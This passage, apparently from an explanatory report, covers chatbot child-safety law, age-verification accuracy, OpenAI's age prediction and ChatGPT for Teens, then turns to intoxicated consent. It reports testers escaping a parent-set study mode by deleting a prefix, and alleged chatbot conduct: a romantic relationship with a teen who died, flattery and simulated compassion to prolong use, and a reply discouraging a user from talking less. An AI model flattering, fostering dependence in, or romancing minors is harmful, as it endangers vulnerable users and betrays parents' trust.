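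The sponsors argue that parents cannot protect children from something they don't know about. Megan Garcia's case is the first of several in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026). Her son Sewell died by suicide at 14 after months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot. She had not known about the relationship. Cruz described the bill as putting parents in charge, in remarks printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. He said companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts, refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, where there is a family account, tell the parents.

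The best-known objection comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) argues that Congress would be choosing one intrusive way of raising children and making every chatbot company build it into its product. Parents expect different things of an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old, and the law doesn't make a 17-year-old get permission to borrow a library book or search Google. Mullin also warns that a full record of a teenager's conversations would attract hackers and lawyers in family disputes. The bill doesn't require companies to check ages, but he expects the threat of liability to push them to do it. The CCIA, a computer industry group, similarly objects in *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026) that federal mandates would replace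 parents' discretion.

Mullin exaggerates when he writes that the bill treats a high school senior like an elementary school pupil, since the senior's parents could consent without opening a family account. But his criticism of the transcripts is persuasive. A lawsuit Nhando describes alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages from 16-year-old Adam Raine for self-harm, and that nobody told his parents. (OpenAI contends that it directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.) If the allegations are true, a prompt alert would have given his parents the information they most needed, without access to everything else he had written.

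The committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 5 August 2026 and sent it to the full Senate, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. Congress considered several bills on minors online in 2026 but enacted none, according to The National Law Review.

A better bill might reduce parents' access as the child grows. The parents of a 9-year-old could read everything, while those of a 16-year-old would only see how long she had spent on the chatbot and get alerts about serious danger. Those alerts could still go to the person causing the danger. The girl with the abusive stepfather would be safer if she could name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive them, and if the stepfather couldn't change the name.

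## How can a system tell that a user is a child?

Any special protection for the girl with the abusive stepfather depends on the chatbot treating her as a child, and it may have only her messages from which to judge her age. A shopkeeper can look at a customer's face and ask for identification. Websites have mostly asked visitors to enter a date of birth, which a child can easily falsify.

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The industry divides it into verification, which relies on a record such as a passport; estimation, which judges age from features such as the face; and inference, which relies on behaviour. OpenAI calls its method "age prediction", but Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* classifies it as inference.

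| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who holds the data | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A typed date of birth | A claimed age | The service | The child lies |
| Inference from behaviour | Account history, topics, hours of use | A guess at whether the user is under 18 | The service | A new account has no history, and some adults have teenage habits |
| Estimation from a face | A selfie or short video | An estimated age | The service or a contractor | Many errors near the age limit; a child borrows an older face |
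| Identity document | A photograph of a passport or licence, often with a selfie | A date of birth | Usually a contractor | A child borrows a document, or an adult has none |
| Device or app-store signal | The birth date on the phone's account | An age range | The phone maker or app store | Somebody entered the wrong date, or the family shares the device |

A typed birth date is some evidence of a user's age. Few adults would pretend to be 14 to get a more limited chatbot, so a user who claims to be a child probably is one. A claim to be an adult is much weaker evidence, because a determined child would make the same claim. Restricting only the children who admit their age also teaches children to lie about it.

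A passport is good evidence of someone's date of birth but not of who is using the device. Comparing the passport photograph with a live selfie helps confirm that the passport belongs to the person taking the check, but an adult can still pass the check and then hand the device to a child.

Phone makers can determine whether a user is a child once for many apps. Apple's Declared Age Range, introduced in 2025, lets an app specify certain ages and receive the range the user falls into. The phone works out the range from the birth date on the account, which a parent has usually entered for a young child, and the parent can decide whether to share the range.

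### How well does a face show age?

NIST, the US government's standards institute, tests algorithms that analyse faces, which companies submit voluntarily. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used photographs that officials had taken for visas, at immigration interviews, at the border and after arrests. According to NIST (2026), the interview photographs have a plain background and show people without glasses, while the border photographs come from a webcam and are often poorly lit or show a turned head. A selfie taken in a teenager's bedroom is probably more like the border photographs.

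One of NIST's tests is based on a rule in British shops, which ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of being 18. The test measures how often an algorithm estimates that 14- to 17-year-olds are over 25. In the first round, Biometric Update reported in 2024, this error rate ranged from 4.7 to 35.3 percent across algorithms on interview photographs, and the lowest rate on border photographs was 13 percent. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate in this test had fallen to 1.7 percent by May 2026. The article also gives one algorithm's false negative rate, the share of people over an age limit who are estimated to be under it, as 6.0 percent for women and 12.8 percent for men.

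Those low rates depend on a seven-year margin between the limit and the pass mark, and the results are much worse without one. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that the most accurate algorithm for ages 13 to 16 in October 2024 was wrong by 1.88 years on average. It correctly placed only 57 percent of 13- to 16-year-olds in that age band, and wrongly placed 8.3 percent of 8- to 12-year-olds in it.

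Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with that average size at every age. A service that admits anyone with an estimated age of 18 or more will then admit about 4.5 percent of 14-year-olds and 42 percent of people aged 17 and a half. Raising the threshold to 25 keeps out nearly all minors, but it also means that 98 percent of 20-year-olds must prove their age with a document. These estimates are too optimistic. Under the bell curve, fewer than one in 1,000 minors would pass as 25, but the best algorithm in NIST's test let through 17 in 1,000, so some children must look far older than the curve allows.

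Australia ran its Age Assurance Technology Trial to prepare for a minimum age of 16 on social media. Its organisers concluded in 2025 that age checks could be effective and private, but that no single method suited every service. They also found that estimating age from a face was less reliable near the age limit. ABC News reported that, in early tests on school pupils, the estimates came within 18 months of the true age 85 percent of the time. The other 15 percent were off by more than 18 months, an error large enough for a system to classify a child of 14 and a half as 16.

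These tests used real photographs of the people whose ages were being estimated. But in July 2025, British users of the chat service Discord reported passing its face check with images of a video-game character.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the owner's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics people talk about. OpenAI doesn't say in either document how much each signal counts or how often the prediction is wrong.

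If the model estimates that a user is under 18, the account moves to a restricted version, even if the birth date on the account is an adult's. OpenAI has called this version ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. Users who give their age as 13 to 17 go there too, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains. Predictions can change, so someone who has used the adult version for a year may get a request by email to verify her age.

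When the system isn't confident, or has too little information, OpenAI applies the version for under-18s. Like silence under the consent rule, a lack of evidence counts against permission. But OpenAI doesn't say how much history the system needs to be confident. A reader commenting on Biometric Update's article asked how many prompts it would take, since a new user has left no data to analyse. Depending on how strictly the rule is read, new users would all start in the teen version, including adults, or all in the adult version, including children.

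An adult who thinks the prediction is wrong can appeal through Persona, an outside company that verifies identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, and checks that the face matches the document. It deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age but never the images, though TechRadar had described the result as a simple yes or no. Once Persona has confirmed that a user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

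In January OpenAI promised that adults placed in the teen version by mistake would "always" have a quick way out. But according to its help page, only users moved out of the adult version by a new prediction are assured that they can verify their age at any time. Others have to check whether their account offers verification, so an adult who was in the teen version from the first day might not have that option.

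Adults soon complained that the system had mistaken them for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers who were put in the teen version, and suggests that new accounts, late hours and questions on teenage subjects might all cause the mistake. A nurse who works nights and uses ChatGPT at three in the morning to work through her son's algebra homework would look like a teenager by most of these signals. Some users said they would rather cancel than send a selfie. These complaints can't show how common the mistake is, because adults whom the system classes correctly have no reason to post about it.

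### The missed minors and the adult mode

The opposite mistake got more attention because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also said it would default to the under-18 version when it could not confirm a user's age.

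In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age system had at one point classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeats this figure and the Journal's estimate that around 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million of them would have had an adult's access. OpenAI answered that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The 12 percent figure comes from one point in the system's development, so the current rate may be higher or lower.

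The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that all eight members of OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI opposed the plan when the company briefed them in January. They expected some adults to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to gain access to the erotic mode.

OpenAI moved the launch from December 2025 to early 2026, postponed it again at the start of March, and put the mode on hold indefinitely later that month. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) lists staff worries about unhealthy attachment and exposure of minors, doubts among investors, and the difficulty of training a model on material that earlier training had taught it to avoid. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that OpenAI was also turning towards business products. The failure to identify some minors was therefore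 only one of several reasons for the hold. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) notes that the mode still had no launch date in September 2026.

### Trading one mistake for the other

If 100 of 1,000 users are minors and the system misses 12 percent of them, it treats 12 minors as adults and restricts the other 88. OpenAI hasn't published how often the system restricts adults by mistake. If the rate is 5 percent, it also restricts 45 of the 900 adults, so about a third of the 133 people it restricts are adults.

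The company can change these numbers without improving the system by requiring stronger or weaker evidence that a user is a minor before restricting an account. The table is calculated by assuming that the system gives each user a score, and that the scores of minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The curves are spaced to produce the 12 and 5 percent above.

| Adults wrongly restricted | Minors treated as adults | Share of restricted users who are adults |
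|---|---|---|
| 9 | 31 | 12% |
| 45 | 12 | 34% |
| 90 | 6 | 49% |
| 180 | 2 | 65% |

Catching each additional minor means restricting more adults than the last one did. Going from 45 restricted adults to 90 catches 6 more minors, or one for every 7 or 8 additional adults restricted. Going from 90 to 180 catches only 4 more, or one for every 20-plus adults. Only better evidence, which moves the two curves apart, reduces both the number of adults restricted and the number of minors missed.

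The share of users who are minors matters as much as the threshold. If only 10 of the 1,000 users were minors, as might be true of tax-filing software, the original settings would restrict about 9 minors and 50 adults, so 85 percent of those restricted would be adults. ChatGPT is closer to the earlier example. It had 800 million weekly users in January 2026, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts*, so about one in eight would have been a minor if the Journal's estimate is right. A 5 percent false-alarm rate would then restrict about 35 million adults.

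As with inferred consent, how likely a user must be to be a minor before a company restricts them depends on how bad each mistake is. If treating a minor as an adult is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, the company should restrict anyone whose chance of being a minor is above one in ten. An easy appeal makes a wrongful restriction less serious, but it doesn't help an adult who can't prove their age because they have no camera and no passport.

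The harm of missing a minor depends on what she is asking for. Mistaking a child for an adult does little harm when the system is explaining photosynthesis, but may do a good deal when it is playing her lover. A single threshold for a whole account ignores this difference. OpenAI could rely on prediction for most uses and require a document only for erotic conversations. If a tenth of the 12 missed minors could get round the document check, about one minor among the original 1,000 users would reach the erotica, and adults who never wanted it wouldn't have to prove their age. This seems better than relying on prediction alone or checking everybody.

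### What the checks cost

People who favour checking ages point out that the alternative is to believe whatever a child types. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* cites the planned erotica as a reason why chatbots urgently need a way to tell children from adults. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) goes further, ranking the safety of teenagers above privacy and freedom when these conflict. Another argument for checking is that a service that mistakes a 12-year-old for an adult will accept consent she isn't able to give and record it as valid.

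The objection is that this protection reduces adults' privacy, because the selfies or passport images they send to a contractor can be stolen. In October 2025 Discord announced that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age appeals. Persona's seven-day storage limit reduces this risk but can't remove it. If 10,000 people a day used the service, up to 70,000 people's selfies or documents would be in storage at any moment.

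Predicting users' ages avoids asking everyone for identity documents, but it requires OpenAI to analyse what people talk about and when, including people who would never have agreed to that. A user who can verify her age can stop the predictions, but only by giving Persona an image of her face or an identity document. Neither option will appeal to a woman who wants advice on leaving her husband, or to a man who wants to know whether he drinks too much, so they may decide not to ask.

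OpenAI puts most of this burden on adults, because users ordinarily don't have to verify anything to keep using the teen version. The 15-year-old who thinks he may be gay can keep asking general questions without showing anyone a document, provided the teen version still answers them. This is an advantage of restricting users whose age is uncertain instead of locking them out.

Some children will get past any of these checks. Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts* predicts this, and cites the trouble the games platform Roblox has had with a similar change. A check can still be worthwhile if it stops the many children who wouldn't look for a way round it, provided the company doesn't assume that everyone who passed is an adult.

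### Would an age range be enough?

Most services don't need a user's name or birth date to check that she is old enough. A bank, government or phone maker that already knows her age could give her a digital token showing only that she is over 18. The European Commission published a prototype app for this in 2025. The strictest designs prevent the issuer from learning where she uses the token and the website from learning who she is.

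This answers much of the privacy objection. But if she shows the same token to two websites, they can compare records and discover that they have the same visitor, so she needs a new one each time. A range can also reveal a birthday. An app that checks every morning whether a boy is over 18 will learn his date of birth on the day the answer changes. The issuer could update everyone's range only four times a year, but then some people would wait up to three months to be treated as adults.

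A private signal can still be wrong. If a father gives his daughter his old phone without changing the account, every app that relies on the phone's age range will treat her as an adult, whereas an app that estimated age from her writing might have detected the error. A correct range carries a different risk, because it identifies the user as a child to every app that receives it, and some of those apps may be made by people who are looking for children. Apple lets parents refuse to share the range, which protects the child from such apps but also leaves legitimate apps without that information.

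Checking only whether a user is over 18 is also too coarse for a company that must treat a 9-year-old and a 16-year-old differently. Ranges such as under 13, 13 to 15 and 16 to 17 would fit consent laws better, but they require more precise evidence of age. In 2024, the best algorithm for estimating teenagers' ages from their faces correctly placed barely more than half of 13- to 16-year-olds in a four-year age band. A service using narrower bands would have to rely on a parent or a document, and many 13-year-olds have neither a passport nor a parent who has set up their phone.

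## What protections apply once a user is treated as a child?

California's SB 1119 requires companies that run companion chatbots to either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Legislators called it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

A parent can lift some of the protections that follow, such as a daily time limit. The child can adjust a few, such as a setting that offers hints instead of answers. Others apply no matter who consents. For example, a chatbot in California may not flirt with a 14-year-old even if she and her mother both agree to it.

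### Whom do the new state laws cover?

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California counts a chatbot as a companion if it gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. That probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. When someone uses an app, the company will mostly learn their age range from the phone or the app store. On the web it will need other evidence, and the attorney general's proposed regulations would not accept a typed birth date. A company that keeps children out altogether only has to check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so.

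New York's law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, covers more systems. It applies to any generative AI system that people talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). It exempts bots for customer service, research or technical assistance only if they can't discuss anything else. It also exempts tools for a business's internal use.

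A company may offer a New York user the banned features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and doesn't actually know that the user is a minor. If it skips the check, it must treat the user as a child, so New York's rule works much like California's. The company must offer at least one way to check age that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

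Section 3 of the New York bill sets the law's start date as 1 January 2027, about nine weeks after Hochul signed it. LaCasse gives the same date in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, but Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* puts the start six months after the signing.

Adam's Law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its rules on how chatbots treat children don't start until 1 July. It repeals the parts of an earlier law, SB 243, that required companies to tell known minors they were talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The repeal isn't delayed, so on a literal reading California will have neither set of rules for six months.

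### What a parent can change

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives every child's account four default settings that only a parent can change. The chatbot keeps no memories between conversations, sends no push notifications, and limits use to one hour per session and two hours per day. If no parent has linked an account, these settings stay in place, so even a 17-year-old who needs more time to study for an exam is limited to two hours that day.

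The law doesn't require companies to give parents a full record of their child's conversations, which the CHATBOT Act would require. But if a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or quickly connect the child to a crisis line. It may notify the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child. The company could therefore connect the girl with the abusive stepfather to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent.

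A separate provision requires the company to notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations. This provision doesn't include the exception for dangerous parents. The company could presumably tell her mother.

OpenAI already gives parents some of these powers in ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a collection of settings, filters and interface features, not a separate app or model. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can block ChatGPT at certain hours, manage some settings and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which now include eating disorders. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, and the teenager can't switch it off.

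### What the child can change

Neither state lets children decide much for themselves. In California, a user aged 16 or over can continue an old conversation, as long as the company doesn't use saved conversations to build a lasting profile of her.

ChatGPT's Study mode, which gives hints and questions in place of answers, leaves more to the child. A teenager or a linked parent can choose hours when new chats start in this mode. If teenagers set the hours themselves as a mild precommitment, it does little harm if they can escape them. It matters more when a parent sets the hours, because the parent may think they control a setting that the teenager controls in practice. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers got out of a parent's study hours by deleting the "@study" prefix from their messages, and that ChatGPT offered them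 a "Show me the answer" button 43 percent of the time during those hours.

### What nobody can change

New York bans twelve features for minors, and neither the child nor a parent can waive any of them. A chatbot may not

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- claim or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
- present output as its own opinion, or make emotional appeals
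- flatter the user
- ask about or comment on the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- reuse what the user disclosed about health, wellbeing or personal matters more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general bans by regulation
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
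- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults
- put keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety guardrails
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

The most unusual of these protections limits the use of a child's earlier disclosures. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that her boyfriend has left her and that she is allergic to peanuts. Under New York's clause, which has no exception for safety, the chatbot may not bring up the boyfriend on Wednesday. That is sensible, since it could use her heartbreak to keep her talking. But it also may not take her allergy into account when she asks for a biscuit recipe. If she wrote on Monday that she wanted to die, it may not consider that on Wednesday when she asks how many painkillers are safe. California's definition of memory excludes information that a company needs to keep a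 child safe, which seems the better rule.

California's list of forbidden chatbot behaviour includes expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, asking for gifts to maintain the relationship and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. Companies also may not sell children's data or use children's conversations to target advertising at them. The two states differ most in how they judge a company's failure to comply and who can take action over it.

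| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Any flattery or sycophancy | Praise that is excessive for the context |
| What the company must do | Not provide the feature | Take reasonable measures to prevent the behaviour |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, and a child who suffers actual harm or her parent |
| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |

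New York's bill doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a chatbot flatters children in 1,000 messages, the maximum penalty might be $25 million if each message counts, or $25,000 if only the feature that produced them does. A court can also order the company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm it trained on that data. California adds independent audits, the first due by 2029, although companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

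Rules already in force in other countries are narrower. Under Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026, companion chatbots must check users' ages before allowing sexually explicit conversations. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services to shield children from pornography and from material that encourages suicide. But Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and sites where users share content, so a chatbot that talks privately with one person can fall outside much of it. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, but only when they do so in ways likely to cause significant harm, whereas New York could penalise a compliment even if it hurt nobody.

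### What companies require on their own

OpenAI added under-18 principles to its Model Spec in December 2025. Under these principles, the model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, point them towards real-world support, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what it will and won't do. The version that came with ChatGPT for Teens is more specific. The model shouldn't suggest that it has personal feelings for a teenager, claim to be conscious, describe itself as physically present, or take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, however mild.

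Anthropic avoids most of these questions by requiring users of its own Claude apps to be 18, though businesses that build on Claude can serve younger people if they add safeguards. Google lets parents give children under 13 access to its Gemini chatbot through a supervised family account, and lets teenagers use it with extra filters. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 and offers them features such as interactive stories instead. A 15-year-old asking the same question may therefore get a full answer, a filtered answer or no access at all, depending on the company.

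### Did ChatGPT's protections work?

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and media, runs the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's researchers tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, then repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts after ChatGPT for Teens launched. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all. On 7 October they rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

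Some of the protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* describes an account whose supposed owner said she had nearly fainted and felt her heart flutter after purging. ChatGPT recognised the danger and said she should tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

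The alerts to parents did much worse. On one new account with a linked parent, a tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes discussing how she had cut herself and wanted to cut deeper. On another, a tester wrote about making a plan to end it all. Neither conversation triggered an alert, nor did conversations of up to an hour on other new accounts. The testers received only four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. If the alerts depend on that history, New York's limit on old disclosures could make them harder to provide.

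OpenAI disputed the findings. A spokesperson said in the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and OpenAI said a technical fault may have added to the delay. Fowler, who worked on the test, replied that alerts also failed well after that period. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts out of fear for a child's immediate safety may get no alert that night.

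The institute also wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 percent of its replies to those 201 prompts before the launch and 23 percent afterwards. It referred the user to a specific medical or mental health professional in 68 percent before and 58 percent afterwards. If the testers ran each prompt once, chance would produce gaps that large only about 2 to 4 times in 100. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two tests, so the new mode didn't necessarily cause the decline.

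Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, which gives it an interest in finding that voluntary protections fail. The OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute, which might create an interest in the opposite finding. The institute says OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual accuracy but had no say over the findings.

Testers using ChatGPT accounts registered to adults wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with remarks about what people are like at 13, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. In New York, a company is liable for what it shows users it actually knows to be minors. A court may have to decide whether a company knows a user's age if its chatbot has acknowledged it in a reply.

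### Eight states go to court

States can also act under laws that are not specific to chatbots. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of making ChatGPT overly agreeable, having it simulate compassion so that people trust it and use it for longer, and misleading consumers about its safety. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

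Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also call ChatGPT a public nuisance. They want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. Stanciuc's *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026) reports that the company also said no system is perfect. The cases are at an early stage, and the states have yet to prove their allegations.

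The claim about misleading consumers matters for parental consent. A father might let his son use ChatGPT because OpenAI has promised an alert in an emergency. If the alert doesn't work as OpenAI described, he consented without information that would probably have changed his decision.

### Would the bans cut children off from help?

The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Meta, argues that S9051B could force companies to restrict minors' access to tutoring, homework help, coding assistants and career platforms, and that its vague language may violate the First Amendment (Stieber, 2026, *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*). Newsom had a similar worry in 2025 when he vetoed an earlier California bill, AB 1064. He wanted protections that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" (veto message, reprinted in a later California Legislature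 analysis).

S9051B allows a chatbot to explain fractions to a child, but its restrictions could cover other ordinary parts of tutoring, such as saying that a paragraph is weak, which sounds like an opinion, or praising the pupil for fixing it. A tutor is also arguably an authority figure. The exemption for technical assistance won't protect a general chatbot, because it can discuss other subjects. A company facing fines of $25,000 might change how its chatbot responds to children, or it might find it cheaper to exclude everyone under 18. A 15-year-old who thinks he may be gay would then lose a private place to ask questions, even though the rules were mostly aimed at chatbots that act as romantic partners.

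Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, raises the problem of vagueness without opposing the law. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, she asks where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. In one of Fowler's examples, a tester told ChatGPT that her friends thought she talked to it too much, and it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." A court could read this as reassurance or as implying a personal relationship.

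Supporters think the danger is too urgent to wait for perfect wording. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, argued that lawmakers must regulate chatbots to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. More than 20 organisations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed it, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026). Supporters can also reply to Tech:NYC that a company can stop its chatbot from posing as a friend and still let it teach algebra.

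That answer is convincing for sexual material, encouragement of self-harm, secrecy and claims to be human, because a tutor needs none of them and one lapse could do grave damage. It is weaker for flattery and opinions, which are hard to separate from ordinary helpfulness and can appear even when developers try to prevent them. For these, California's test of whether praise is excessive for the context seems fairer, although companies will dispute that too. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed even SB 1119 as too prescriptive unless legislators amended it.

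### Does any of this reduce harm?

Nobody has yet shown that these measures make children safer. The main parts of both laws have not yet taken effect, and the institute's test measured what ChatGPT wrote to adults posing as teenagers, not how such replies affect real teenagers. A hotline number in a reply doesn't help a child who ignores it, and a trusted adult may help more.

Time limits have been tried the longest, with discouraging results. In 2011 South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and six in the morning. Researchers found little change in how long children slept, and the government dropped the rule a decade later. Adults who chose their own app limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues did use their phones less, but they were no happier. OpenAI reports that fewer than 2 percent of its teenage users spent more than three consecutive hours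 on ChatGPT. That suggests very long sessions are uncommon, but it doesn't show how many teenagers California's one-hour limit would interrupt, or whether the interruption would help them.

The most serious harms are rare, so only a very large study could detect a change in how often they happen. Suppose one teenager in 1,000 goes to hospital for self-harm each year, and a safeguard would prevent a tenth of those cases. A trial would need about 1.5 million teenagers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations besides the chatbot companies have access to that many. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually, so for a time some teenagers had the new protections while similar teenagers did not. Independent researchers could compare how the two groups fared if OpenAI shared the data and families agreed to link it to health records.

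## Can an intoxicated person give valid consent?

Someone who is too drunk to make a decision at midnight can probably make it by lunchtime, while a 13-year-old will still be too young for some decisions next week. Intoxication also comes in degrees. Director (2022) points out in *Sober Thoughts on Drunken Consent* that a person can consent after one drink but not when too drunk to communicate, and calls the range between the two the "gray area". The University at Buffalo's *Alcohol and Rape* quotes an example in this range from the philosopher Nicholas Dixon, in which a student at a party is well over the driving limit, slurring her words and unsteady on her feet, but knows where she is and whom she is talking to.

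Some American universities treat all degrees of intoxication alike. Director quotes the University of Tulsa's policy that "[a]n intoxicated person cannot give consent." Read literally, this means that a married couple who have sex after sharing two bottles of wine have each wronged the other. But if any yes from a drunk person counted as valid consent, however drunk they were, a stranger could take their savings just by getting them to agree. The law avoids both extremes, though in different ways for contracts, medicine and sex.

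### A sale, an operation and a night together

Under American contract law, a drunk person can cancel an agreement if the other side had reason to know that she couldn't reasonably understand it or act reasonably in relation to it, according to section 16 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of that law. Such an agreement is voidable, meaning it stands unless she cancels it. She can cancel even if she got drunk by choice, according to Page's *Nature Of Drunkenness In Contract Law*, part of an old treatise. *Persons who are Intoxicated*, from RVCC's college textbook, explains that she must then return what she received, unless she used it up while drunk.

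Ordinary drunkenness is rarely enough to invalidate a contract. In 1954 Virginia's highest court made a man named Zehmer sell his farm for $50,000 under an agreement he had written on the back of a restaurant bill after an evening of drinking. He said he had been drunk and joking. The court found that he had understood what he was signing and that the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously.

Doctors ask whether the patient can make this decision now. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, they must presume she can. She lacks capacity only if a disturbance of her mind or brain, which may be temporary, leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. The Act's code of practice includes the effects of alcohol and drugs among such disturbances. The doctor should delay the decision if it can wait and she is likely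 to regain capacity.

A blood test can't replace this assessment. According to *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, a guide for emergency crews, a patient with a high tolerance may have capacity despite a lot of alcohol or opioids in her blood. A heavy drinker whose level has dropped may be delirious from withdrawal and less able to decide than when she was drunk. Waiting for a patient to sober up doesn't help everyone. *Shades of grey* (Kane, Broderick and colleagues, 2024) discusses a fictitious patient with alcohol-related brain damage who has to decide whether to move into a care home. His difficulties may remain long after he is sober.

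In English law on sexual offences, a person consents if she "agrees by choice, and has the freedom and capacity to make that choice". The leading judgment on intoxication and consent is the Court of Appeal's *R v Bree* (2007). Benjamin Bree, 25, and a 19-year-old student had sex after a night of heavy drinking. She had vomited repeatedly and remembered only parts of what happened. She said she hadn't wanted sex, and he said she had agreed. The prosecution first argued that she had been unconscious for most of it, then accepted that she had been able to choose but argued that she had not agreed. The Court of Appeal quashed Bree's conviction because the trial judge hadn't explained to the jury how her drinking affected the questions of capacity and consent, not because it found that she had consented.

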